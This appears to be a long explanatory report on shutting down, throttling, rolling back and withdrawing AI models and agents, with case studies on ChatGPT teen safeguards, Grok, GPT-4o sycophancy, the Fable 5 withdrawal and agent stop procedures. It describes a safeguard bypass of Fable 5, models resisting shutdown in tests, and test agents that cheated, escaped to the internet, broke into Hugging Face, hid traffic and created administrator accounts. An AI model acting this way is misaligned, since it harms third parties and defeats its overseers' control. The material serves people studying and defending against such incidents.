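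More recently, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of these before the launch and 23% after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

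About 20 fewer prompts drew a hotline number, a somewhat larger drop than chance would usually produce if each prompt was run once. That is worrying for a product that OpenAI marketed as safer, but an answer without a hotline number isn't always a bad one. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) notes that the clinical reviewers considered much of the crisis advice sound.

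The group also tested alerts to parents. Testers used more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts to write to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, in some cases for an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the group's research arm, reported in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that no alerts arrived, although the Los Angeles Times mentions a handful. OpenAI replied that alerts can take a few hours to become active after a parent links the accounts, that most of the testing may have happened before then, and that a technical fault may have added to the delay.

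If OpenAI is right, the test provides little evidence about accounts that parents linked months ago. It still reveals a real gap, because a parent may well link the accounts after noticing that something is wrong, in which case the first few hours matter most.

### When ending the chat does harm

Suicide prevention experts told NPR that human connection is critical, which leads to a clinical objection to the harsher steps. A person who has finally admitted to wanting to die may take the closing of the chat as one more rejection. Closing it could also end the only conversation in which the danger is visible, because some users have told nobody else. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months, while her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how bad things were.

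However, a model that has begun to agree with a user's reasons for dying, or to discuss methods, does more harm with each reply. Stopping it is right even if the user feels abandoned. The best response is probably to stop the model but keep contact with the user. The application could replace the model's reply with a fixed message, keep the chat open and offer one button that connects the user to a crisis line. In factory safety terms, this is closest to a category 2 stop, which brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on.

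Anthropic's ban on ending chats when risk is imminent fits this view. OpenAI's plan to end chats in which the user fixates on violence is harder to judge. Someone who keeps returning to the idea of hurting others may be in crisis too, and by ending the chat abruptly the company could lose its best chance to calm them or to learn how serious the threat is. But hours of detailed talk could strengthen the fixation. OpenAI says it is working with mental health and violence prevention experts, but it has published no count of chats ended.

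### Who gets to read the chat

People tell chatbots things they hide from their families, and they may stop if they think an employee could read the conversation or call the police. When OpenAI disclosed its review process in August 2025, many users were angry, according to Al-Sibai at Futurism. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether the company scanned every chat, including those of subscribers who had opted out of training, and which country's police it would call.

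OpenAI replies that reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and owe users confidentiality. A stronger argument is that human review also protects users. Without it, the company would have to act on the classifier's output alone, and a false alarm could lead it to message a user's parent or close their account. Tech Policy Press questions whether teenagers' safety and privacy must always conflict. The notices to parents and contacts support that doubt, because they alert someone who can help without revealing what the user wrote.

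Police referral is harder to defend on these grounds because the user hasn't agreed to it, and a police visit can make things worse. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which discusses a law to make such reports mandatory, accepts that a visit may startle someone who has broken no law and lead to serious harm. It proposes that experts screen cases first, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

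Police can also ask the company for user data. OpenAI (2026) will hand it over in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026 and 146 requests for the content of chats or other data.

OpenAI treats the risk of suicide differently from the risk of violence, which seems reasonable. A suicidal adult can choose a contact in advance, and a message from a friend is less likely to go wrong than a visit from the police. Consent can't work the same way for violence, since few people planning an attack would choose someone to be warned about it. The company then has to act without permission, and the case for doing so depends on how often it is right. Looser criteria will catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but also more people who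 were venting or writing fiction. OpenAI has not said how many of its 200 referrals fell into each group.

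## Throttling, rolling back and withdrawing a model

If an update makes a model validate people's delusions, the same harm appears in thousands of conversations at once. Banning one user won't fix this, so the operator has to act on the whole service. The measures range in severity from slowing the service for some customers to withdrawing the model from all of them.

### Slowing accounts and switching off features

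One common kind of rate limit gives each account a stock of credits. Each request uses one, and the gateway adds new ones at a fixed rate until the stock is full. For example, if an account can hold 10 credits and gains 50 a minute, a user who has been idle can send 10 requests at once, then about one every 1.2 seconds. When the account has no credits left, the gateway refuses further requests, usually with HTTP code 429 ("too many requests"). The operator can tighten the limit by changing one number.

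A tighter rate limit reduces the volume of harm but doesn't make any single reply safer, so it works best against people who need many attempts. If an attacker needs 5,000 tries to get around a filter, the attack takes 100 minutes at 50 tries a minute and nearly 17 hours at 5 a minute. With 100 accounts, however, the attacker could finish in 10 minutes even at the lower limit. Ansari lists queries spread over many false identities among the threats that come from users rather than developers or deployers. A rate limit also doesn't protect someone in crisis, because a single bad answer may be enough to harm them.

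An operator might use a feature flag to switch off image editing while leaving chat running. Programmers must write the code in advance to check the flag when the function starts and do something sensible if it is off. If image editing and image generation share a flag, the operator can't stop one without the other. The company should also test the off setting regularly, because code that nobody has run for a year may well crash when it is needed.

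An operator can apply a flag to only some users, such as those in one country or on one price plan. The gateway can look up an account's plan and estimate the user's country from their IP address. The estimate is wrong when a virtual private network makes the user's traffic appear to come from another country.

### Two partial stops at Grok

xAI has used several of these tools on Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account posted antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler. xAI turned off the account's text replies that day, though the account could still answer with images. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the account. The update was live for 16 hours and had revived old instructions that made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok.

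Turning off text replies was sensible because it stopped the harmful output before anyone had found the cause. But 16 hours is a long time for a fault that anyone on X could see.

In the second case, around the new year, X users had Grok edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to make them appear nearly undressed. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered both for free. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

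The limit of 9 January seems to restrict the wrong thing. It reduced the number of people who could make the pictures and tied the rest to a payment card, but the person in the photograph suffers just as much when the user has paid. The rule of 14 January fits the harm better because it depends on what the edit does. X could also have switched off all edits to photographs until that rule was ready. This would have annoyed many people with harmless requests, but it seems the better choice for a few days.

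### How a circuit breaker works

People had to notice the trouble at Grok before anyone acted. A circuit breaker acts on a measurement instead. The names of its states come from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit carries current, so "closed" means that the service is running and "open" means that it is cut off. The usual algorithm goes like this:

1. While the breaker is closed, requests pass normally. The software counts how many replies set off an alarm in a recent window, such as the last 60 seconds.
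2. If the share of alarms reaches a threshold, and the window holds enough requests to judge by, the breaker opens.
3. While it is open, every request goes to the fallback.
4. After a cooling-off period, the breaker lets through a small number of trial requests and counts the alarms again. Programmers call this state "half-open".
5. If there are few alarms, the breaker closes and the count starts afresh. If there are many, it opens again, often for longer.

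Suppose an image tool handles 100 requests a second, so a 60-second window holds 6,000. Normally 0.1% of replies set off an alarm, which makes 6 in the window. The operator sets the threshold at 0.5%, or 30 alarms. Then a faulty setting raises the alarm rate to 2%, or two a second. As the window moves forward, it gains two alarms and loses 0.1 of an old one each second:

alarms in the window after t seconds = 6 + 1.9 × t

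The count reaches 30 after about 13 seconds. With a first cooling-off period of five minutes, and a rule that the breaker closes only if 500 trial requests bring no more than two alarms, the incident might run as follows:

| Time | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Closed | The faulty setting takes effect |
| 14:00:13 | Open | The window reaches 30 alarms, and users get the fallback |
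| 14:05:13 | Half-open | 500 trial requests bring 9 alarms |
| 14:05:18 | Open | The wait doubles to 10 minutes, during which an engineer restores the old setting |
| 14:15:18 | Half-open | 500 trial requests bring 1 alarm |
| 14:15:23 | Closed | Normal service resumes |

The faulty setting produced about 34 alarms. It would have produced about 3,700 if a person had taken 31 minutes to stop the tool, as in the earlier slow-halt example. But keeping the number down meant sending some 90,000 requests to the fallback, nearly all of them harmless.

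A threshold of 0.2%, or 12 alarms, would make the breaker react sooner, but about 2% of normal minutes would have 12 or more alarms by chance, causing almost 30 false trips a day. On a quiet service with one request a second, a single alarm is 1.7% of the requests in the window, which is why the algorithm needs a minimum number of requests.

A malicious user could also trip the breaker. In the example, 24 extra alarms within a minute are enough, so one account allowed 50 requests a minute could shut down the tool for everyone. Counting at most one alarm per account in each window would make this much harder.

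Engineers designed circuit breakers for faults such as a payment server that stops responding, where a customer whose trial request fails sees an error message. With a generative model, a failed trial may show a user harmful output. Running the trial on stored test prompts, or holding back each trial reply until a filter has checked it, would be safer. The breaker counts the filter's alarms, so it will never open for a kind of harm that the filter doesn't recognise.

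### How quickly a change reaches the servers

Once a person or a circuit breaker triggers a stop, the command has to reach every server. In the fastest common arrangement, each server keeps the flag's value in memory, where checking it takes almost no time, and a central service pushes changes over an open connection. Polling, in which each server requests the current configuration at intervals, is slower. The slowest method is a new release, in which engineers change the code, test it and replace the running copies in stages.

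The table uses the earlier example of a service that produces one harmful reply a second. The delays are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a large service.

| Method | Assumed delay | Harmful replies before the stop is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Flag in memory, with pushed changes | 1 second | 1 |
| Configuration polled every 60 seconds | 0 to 60 seconds, depending on the server | 30 |
| New release | 25 minutes to build and test, then 20 minutes to replace the servers | 2,100 |

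Moving from a new release to polling prevents more than 2,000 harmful replies, and then moving to a pushed flag prevents another 29. The second improvement hardly matters if people take 20 minutes to decide. It matters more when a circuit breaker decides, or when a single output can do great damage.

With both fast methods, a server that loses contact with the central service normally keeps the last value it received, so a stop may miss the servers that are already in trouble. The operator can program a server to switch off a risky feature after two minutes without contact, but then a fault in the flag service will also disable the feature.

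Replies already in progress are another gap. If the server checks the flag only when a request arrives, these replies will finish even after the flag changes. At 1,000 requests a second and ten seconds per reply, about 10,000 replies are in progress at any moment. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, about ten of those are harmful. To stop them, the server has to check the flag again while the model is writing.

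### Why old code may not bring back old behaviour

A rollback is attractive because the operator doesn't have to understand the fault. If Tuesday's version caused trouble and Monday's did not, engineers can restore Monday's and investigate later. This often works for ordinary software, but a generative model's behaviour depends on its weights, standing instructions, filters, settings and tools, and on whatever text the system gives it. Restoring one of these leaves the others unchanged. In the Grok incident of July 2025, an older language model would probably have echoed the same extremist posts, because it would have been following the same instructions.

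The operator therefore needs a record of which versions ran together. If it restores the old weights, for example, it must also restore the old activation probe. The older versions may also have a weakness that the newer ones fixed. Deployers face another problem when the developer changes a model without changing its name. The furniture shop could restore all its own code and still get different answers.

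Rolling back a model does not normally change the chat history or stored notes that also shape its replies. Suppose a flattering model has spent three days telling a user to stop taking medication. After the operator restores the earlier model, it still receives those replies as input when the user continues the chat, and it may continue giving similar advice. If the product stores notes about users, the problem can carry over into later chats. The operator may have to delete or correct the affected replies and notes, or at least start affected users in a new conversation.

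Because a model's output is partly random, one good answer after a rollback is weak evidence that the fault is gone. A better check is to run many trials of the prompts that exposed the fault and compare the rate of bad answers with the rate before the update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update is among the better documented cases because the company published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

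OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched the early signs for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post from Tuesday 29 April in which Sam Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and he hoped it would reach paying users later that day.

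About five days passed between the first exposure and the end of the rollback, and OpenAI spent roughly three of them detecting the problem and deciding what to do. It was right to change the system prompt first, as a stopgap during the day the rollback took, because a new prompt can take effect in minutes and needs no new model. OpenAI says it meant the prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it has not published any measurement of how well the prompt worked.

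A circuit breaker would probably not have helped, because the usual measurements looked good. OpenAI's automated tests showed no problems, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A circuit breaker based on the same ratings would not have tripped, because the ratings were favorable. An operator that trains a model on one measure of success needs a different measure to decide when to stop it.

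OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before a launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics look good. It had introduced the update as a minor change, without announcing it. Users who noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely therefore had no announcement to connect it with, which must have slowed their complaints.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

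Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is a different kind of case, since the company did not think a stop was necessary. It had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later both were gone. The events of the last day, in US Eastern time, ran as follows:

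| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model |
| 1 pm | By phone, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a written directive |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
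| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service announces that it is revoking access |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost Fable 5 |

The first three entries and the last come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The time of the directive comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The times of the two notices come from IsDown, a service that copies companies' status pages. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives 12:50 am on 13 June, and a list on IsDown (2026) shows that this is universal time. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) gives 1:26 am for Amazon's notice, presumably also in universal time.

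An Anthropic source told Axios that the government offered 90 minutes before it would impose export controls, so the 90 minutes were a deadline for avoiding an order. The deadline passed at 2:30 pm, and the order followed almost three hours later. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reports the 90 minutes, citing a source familiar with Anthropic, so both accounts come from the company's side. Perez notes that the directive itself is unpublished.

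These times also don't show how fast Anthropic can switch off a model, because they combine the time taken to decide with the time taken to carry out the decision. About three and a half hours passed between the directive and the status notice, and more than four and a half between the directive and users losing access. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues talked with officials after learning that controls were coming, and nobody outside the company knows when it gave its engineers the instruction.

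Cutting off access also involved other firms. Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its programming assistant, Copilot, the same day but kept the older Claude models running, which gave customers an obvious fallback.

The two sides disagreed about whether the bypass justified any of this. Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers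 had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to keep this ability from attackers. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the government may have worried more about what else a bypass might allow than about the examples in the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. That is a fair criticism of how the company handled the warning, even if the bypass was minor. A temporary, voluntary limit on cybersecurity requests might have been enough.

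Anthropic has since proposed a way to score such findings and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, the company says it will start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A shared scale would help a company and a government judge a finding by the same criteria. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on added ability, but Anthropic drafted the criteria after losing the argument over that finding.

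### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

The directive still allowed US citizens to use both models, so in principle Anthropic could have kept the service running for them. But the directive took effect immediately, and the company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Restricting access by location would have been much easier than restricting it by nationality. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, according to Fortune. But an internet address doesn't establish nationality, since a French student may be using one in Ohio or an American tourist one in Paris. A payment card doesn't either, because it only shows where a bank issued it. Anthropic would have had to collect and check passports or similar documents, and if the check wrongly passed 1% of a million foreign users, there would still have been 10,000 breaches of the order.

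Business customers make the problem harder because when a company builds Fable 5 into its own product, requests reach Anthropic's gateway under that company's key and may carry no information about the people who typed them. Ansari discusses a similar difficulty with proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Those proposals suit the training of models, where a few identifiable customers book large jobs, but are harder to apply to finished models, which receive huge numbers of requests, often from other programs.

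The order also applied to Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were born abroad and needed the models for their work. Even offering a version only for internal use would have required the company to determine which employees the order covered.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig says developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower stop if a government issued a similar order, but every user would have to provide identity documents in advance. For most products, the burden seems to outweigh the benefit. The requirement is more reasonable for a model that the company already restricts to known organisations.

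### The return in stages

The government first relaxed its restrictions on 26 June, when it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the government's letter, which removed the need for an export licence for the organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. This avoided the earlier problem because permission now depended on belonging to a listed organisation, which a gateway can check from the account.

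On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. According to Engadget and DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Government researchers tested the versions of the safeguards from before and after Anthropic added its new classifier, and Anthropic says the researchers found both extremely strong.

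Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. On most subscription plans, users could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to pay for credits. Anthropic gave no safety reason for this cap, but a company unsure of a repair could use the same kind of cap to limit the harm from a mistake. Anthropic announced that access was back on 1 July, but the day before, it had promised only that Fable 5 would return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. It was also still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners.

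Perez calls the sequence a structured reopening and observes that laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this stage. The model sensibly went first to identifiable organisations with a defensive purpose, and then to everyone once a new filter was in place. This is much like a circuit breaker's trial requests, except that a government decides when to restore full access.

### What withdrawal cannot reach

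Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it had kept the weights private and the cloud companies cooperated. If a developer refuses to stop a model, whoever runs the machines can intervene. A cloud company can close the developer's account, and a data centre can disconnect or power down its equipment. Ansari cites work by Heim and colleagues, who argue that computing providers could act as record-keepers and enforcers for governments. But cutting a model off at one provider may not be enough. Fable 5 ran on three outside clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform, so anyone trying to stop it against the company's will would have had to act at all of them.

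*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives preliminary grades to the technology for such measures. Data-centre controls got the top grade, meaning they face no technological hurdles. Chips with built-in enforcement mechanisms got the lowest, for technology that lacks even working prototypes. The grades do not measure how precisely a control can target a model. Cutting power to a data centre would stop every program on its machines, perhaps including a hospital's records system.

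An off-switch built into the chip is meant to work even when the machine's owner doesn't cooperate. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design in which the manufacturer would build thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip, and the chip would work only with a valid licence. The blocks check the licence's digital signature, so nobody can forge a licence without the secret signing key. Each licence must also match a new random number from the chip, so the owner can't reuse an old one. Because there are thousands of blocks, an attacker with a laboratory can't free the chip by disabling just one.

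A chip that needs a current licence to run stops by default if the authority withholds the next one. If each licence lasted a week, a model could run for up to seven days after the authority decided to halt it. Hourly licences would be faster, but a fault in the licensing service could cut off thousands of harmless users within the hour. Whoever held the key used to sign licences would have great power over other people's computers, and a thief who stole it could keep forbidden chips running. The design also does nothing about chips already in use, and a chip without a licence stops all its work, whatever model it is running.

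Models with released weights are the hardest to withdraw because the developer can't recall copies that other people have saved. The developer can ask hosting sites to delete the file, and cloud companies can refuse to run it, but these steps only make the model less convenient to obtain. Ansari reports Alexander's argument that capable open models have made control through a few large computing providers partly obsolete, and Gomes's argument that restricting open models without also governing hardware just moves the risk elsewhere.

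Barnett and colleagues consider what developers could do before release. Developers could offer access through their own servers, which needs no new technology. They could also design models that run only on particular hardware or that resist further training, but both of these got the lowest grade for readiness. For now, a developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model has to keep the weights to itself. It can still publish them later, once it has corrected faults found during months of use on its own servers.

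## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

A developer that hosts its own model can stop it from generating text. But if the model was running an agent, harm may continue because other software may already be carrying out the agent's instructions.

Suppose the furniture shop uses an agent for purchasing, and the model's host cuts it off mid-task. The agent has queued 40 supplier orders, and the queue's software keeps sending them. It has started two sub-agents to handle parts of the job, and one of them runs on another company's model. The agent is still logged in to a supplier's website, and an access key it created for the stock database still works for any program that holds it. It has also withdrawn $900 from one of the shop's bank accounts but has not yet deposited it in the other.

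A rollback would give the shop an earlier model, but the orders would still go out and the $900 would still be missing.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes that a deployed system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each firm's role is distinct, and that these assumptions are less reliable for agents. They also think the Act's rules on human oversight suit agents badly, because companies build agents to work largely without people. A simple off-switch depends on similar assumptions, since whoever uses it has to know what it will stop and what will carry on.

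### The order of a stop

To stop everything the agent has set going, the operator needs to take seven steps:

1. Freeze new actions. The program that carries out the agent's requests rejects all of them, and the queue stops releasing jobs. A feature flag can do this within seconds.
2. Revoke credentials. The operator cancels the agent's keys and tokens, including any it created, and logs it out of every open session.
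3. Cut network access. The agent's machines lose their connection to everything except the systems that responders need.
4. Stop sub-agents. The operator ends each one and repeats the first three steps for it.
5. Settle or reverse unfinished work. A separate program or a person completes or cancels whatever the agent left half done.
6. Keep the logs. Responders preserve the record of what the agent did, along with copies of the affected machines.
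7. Confirm that activity has ceased. Somebody checks the outside services as well as the agent's own machines.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so no step should depend on the agent's cooperation. If the agent is attacking something, the first four steps should happen almost simultaneously. If it has only made a mistake, the operator can let it finish its current action before revoking anything, as in a category 1 stop.

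Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately, because many services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the system that issued it. If tokens last an hour, an agent that acts every two seconds could take up to 1,800 more actions after the operator cancels its access. With five-minute tokens, it could take up to 150. The operator also may not know about every credential the agent has, especially if the agent found some itself. An agent that has obtained a signing key, the secret used to make tokens valid, can issue itself new tokens until the operator replaces the key. Cutting the network helps because it also stops anyone from using unknown credentials from the agent's machines, though not from anywhere else.

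Sub-agents are easy to miss for the same reason. One solution is to give each one a permit that expires after a minute unless a central service renews it. Like the expiring chip licences, these permits stop even a sub-agent that nobody remembered, but a fault in the central service would stop harmless work too.

Keeping the logs is sixth on the list, but responders have to start doing it before they delete or rebuild anything. Cutting the network can also stop a machine from sending its last records, so the agent's actions should go to a separate log as they happen.

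The last step takes patience, because an hour without activity is weak evidence that a system has stopped. A system with one job scheduled for midnight will be quiet all afternoon. Responders should check schedules as well as traffic. They should also watch for attempts to use revoked credentials, since any attempt means that something is still running or that somebody has a copy of the credentials.

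### Halted between a debit and a credit

The missing $900 shows how the fifth step works. The shop keeps its money for running costs at one bank and its refund money at another, so during a transfer there is always a moment when the money has left one account and not reached the other. If both accounts were at one bank, its database could record the withdrawal and the deposit together, or record neither.

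The shop therefore needs checkpoints, which are saved records of how far a task has progressed. Before the transfer, the program that acts for the agent writes "transfer 1041, $900, planned" in a log that the agent can't change. It writes "debited" when the first bank confirms the debit and "credited" when the second bank confirms the credit. After a halt, a recovery program reads the last checkpoint:

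| Last checkpoint | What is uncertain | What the recovery program does |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The debit may have gone through just before the halt | Asks the first bank about transfer 1041, then cancels it if there was no debit, or treats it as "debited" |
| Debited | The credit may have gone through just before the halt | Asks the second bank, then marks the transfer complete, or finishes or reverses it |
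| Credited | Nothing | Marks the transfer complete |

The program has to check whether the credit went through, because a halt can come between the bank's action and the checkpoint that records it. If the program repeated the credit without checking, the refund account might receive $1,800. Many payment systems guard against this by processing each reference number only once.

If the second bank has not received the money, the shop can finish the transfer, which makes sense if the transfer was correct and the shop stopped the agent for another reason. If the transfer looks wrong, the shop can instead take a compensating action, a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Here, that means paying $900 back into the first account. Either way, the shop reaches a safe state, with all the money in one known place and no program about to move it again.

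Compensation doesn't erase the original transfer. The first account's statement will show $900 going out and $900 coming back. If a payment to a supplier bounced in between, the shop may owe a fee that the reversal doesn't cover.

The recovery program needs its own credentials, because the operator has just revoked the agent's. These should let it complete or reverse transfers in the log but not start new ones. The program should be ordinary software, written and tested in advance. If a bank is offline, it tries again later and eventually hands the case to a person. For a longer task, it usually undoes the steps in reverse order. If the agent ordered chairs, booked a van to collect them and paid the driver a deposit, the program would recover the deposit, then cancel the van, then cancel the chairs.

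Suddenly stopping a busy agent can leave many tasks half finished. Suppose it runs 30 transfers at a time, and each spends two of its three seconds between the debit and the credit. A sudden stop would leave about 20 transfers debited but not credited.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

The shop can move money back and forth between its own accounts, but it has much less power over anything that has left its control. Gardhouse and colleagues recall that when Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The newspaper could ask for the console back, but it couldn't reverse the gift by changing a record.

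For actions like these, the safeguard has to come first:

| Action | What is still possible after a stop | What to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing customers | Sending a correction | A ten-minute delay, and approval for mass mailings |
| Paying an outsider | Asking for the money back | Approval above a set sum |
| Deleting records | Restoring a backup, if there is one | A 30-day holding area, with approval for permanent deletion |
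| Publishing private data | Removing the original, but not other people's copies | Approval every time |
| Shipping goods | Asking the customer to return them | Approval for unusual orders |
| Moving machinery near people | Treating injuries and repairing damage | Approval, plus the machine's own safety controls |

When an action needs a person's approval, the software that performs the action should enforce that requirement. Telling the agent to ask first is weaker, because the agent may ignore the instruction. The person approving should be able to check exactly what the action will do, including details such as the payee and amount of a payment, and the approval should cover only that action.

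An agent should need approval only for irreversible actions. If it takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes a minute, approving everything would take someone more than three hours a day, and that person would probably stop reading the requests. If only six of the actions are irreversible, approving only those takes six minutes. Delays and holding areas make more actions reversible, which leaves fewer for a person to check.

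### How the Hugging Face intrusion ended

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do. According to Perez, 700 of the about 1,200 agents involved took part in the intrusion.

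OpenAI's technical report is the source for most of the events below. The source for the end of the intrusion on 13 July is noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the source for the announcement on 16 July is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in universal time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
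| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym and advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After agents overload a shared service, OpenAI takes it offline and revokes their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts network access, and the agents' last action there follows at 14:14 |
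| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 and starts stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the research model's family has shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from that family and shuts it down |

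Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. The agents had been inside for nearly 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The company later set up its alerts to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

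Hugging Face's response followed much of the sequence above. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. This was sensible because, according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, and responders had to decode the agents' disguised traffic to find the rest. Revoking the credentials could not recover the four private code repositories that the agents had downloaded.

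When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack logs, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they resembled an attack. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run itself. A response team should choose and test such a model before an incident.

Hugging Face could not stop the agents at their source, and the agents kept working on OpenAI's internal systems for six more days. On 19 July, unusual account activity triggered an alert at OpenAI, but staff only later linked the activity to ExploitGym. More than five and a half hours passed before OpenAI first acted to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. OpenAI did not block all new launches of the test until the next day.

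One stop command would not have been enough, because the agents did not report to a single parent agent that OpenAI could halt. They belonged to separate test runs and picked up one another's work through shared messages, so ending one run would not have stopped the others. During the cleanup, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that they had used as a message board.

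Attribution was slow as well. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July and reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. This was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible, four days after the public announcement and nine days after the agents entered the production systems. Until then, neither company knew that the agents were OpenAI's, so Hugging Face did not know to call the company that could stop them.

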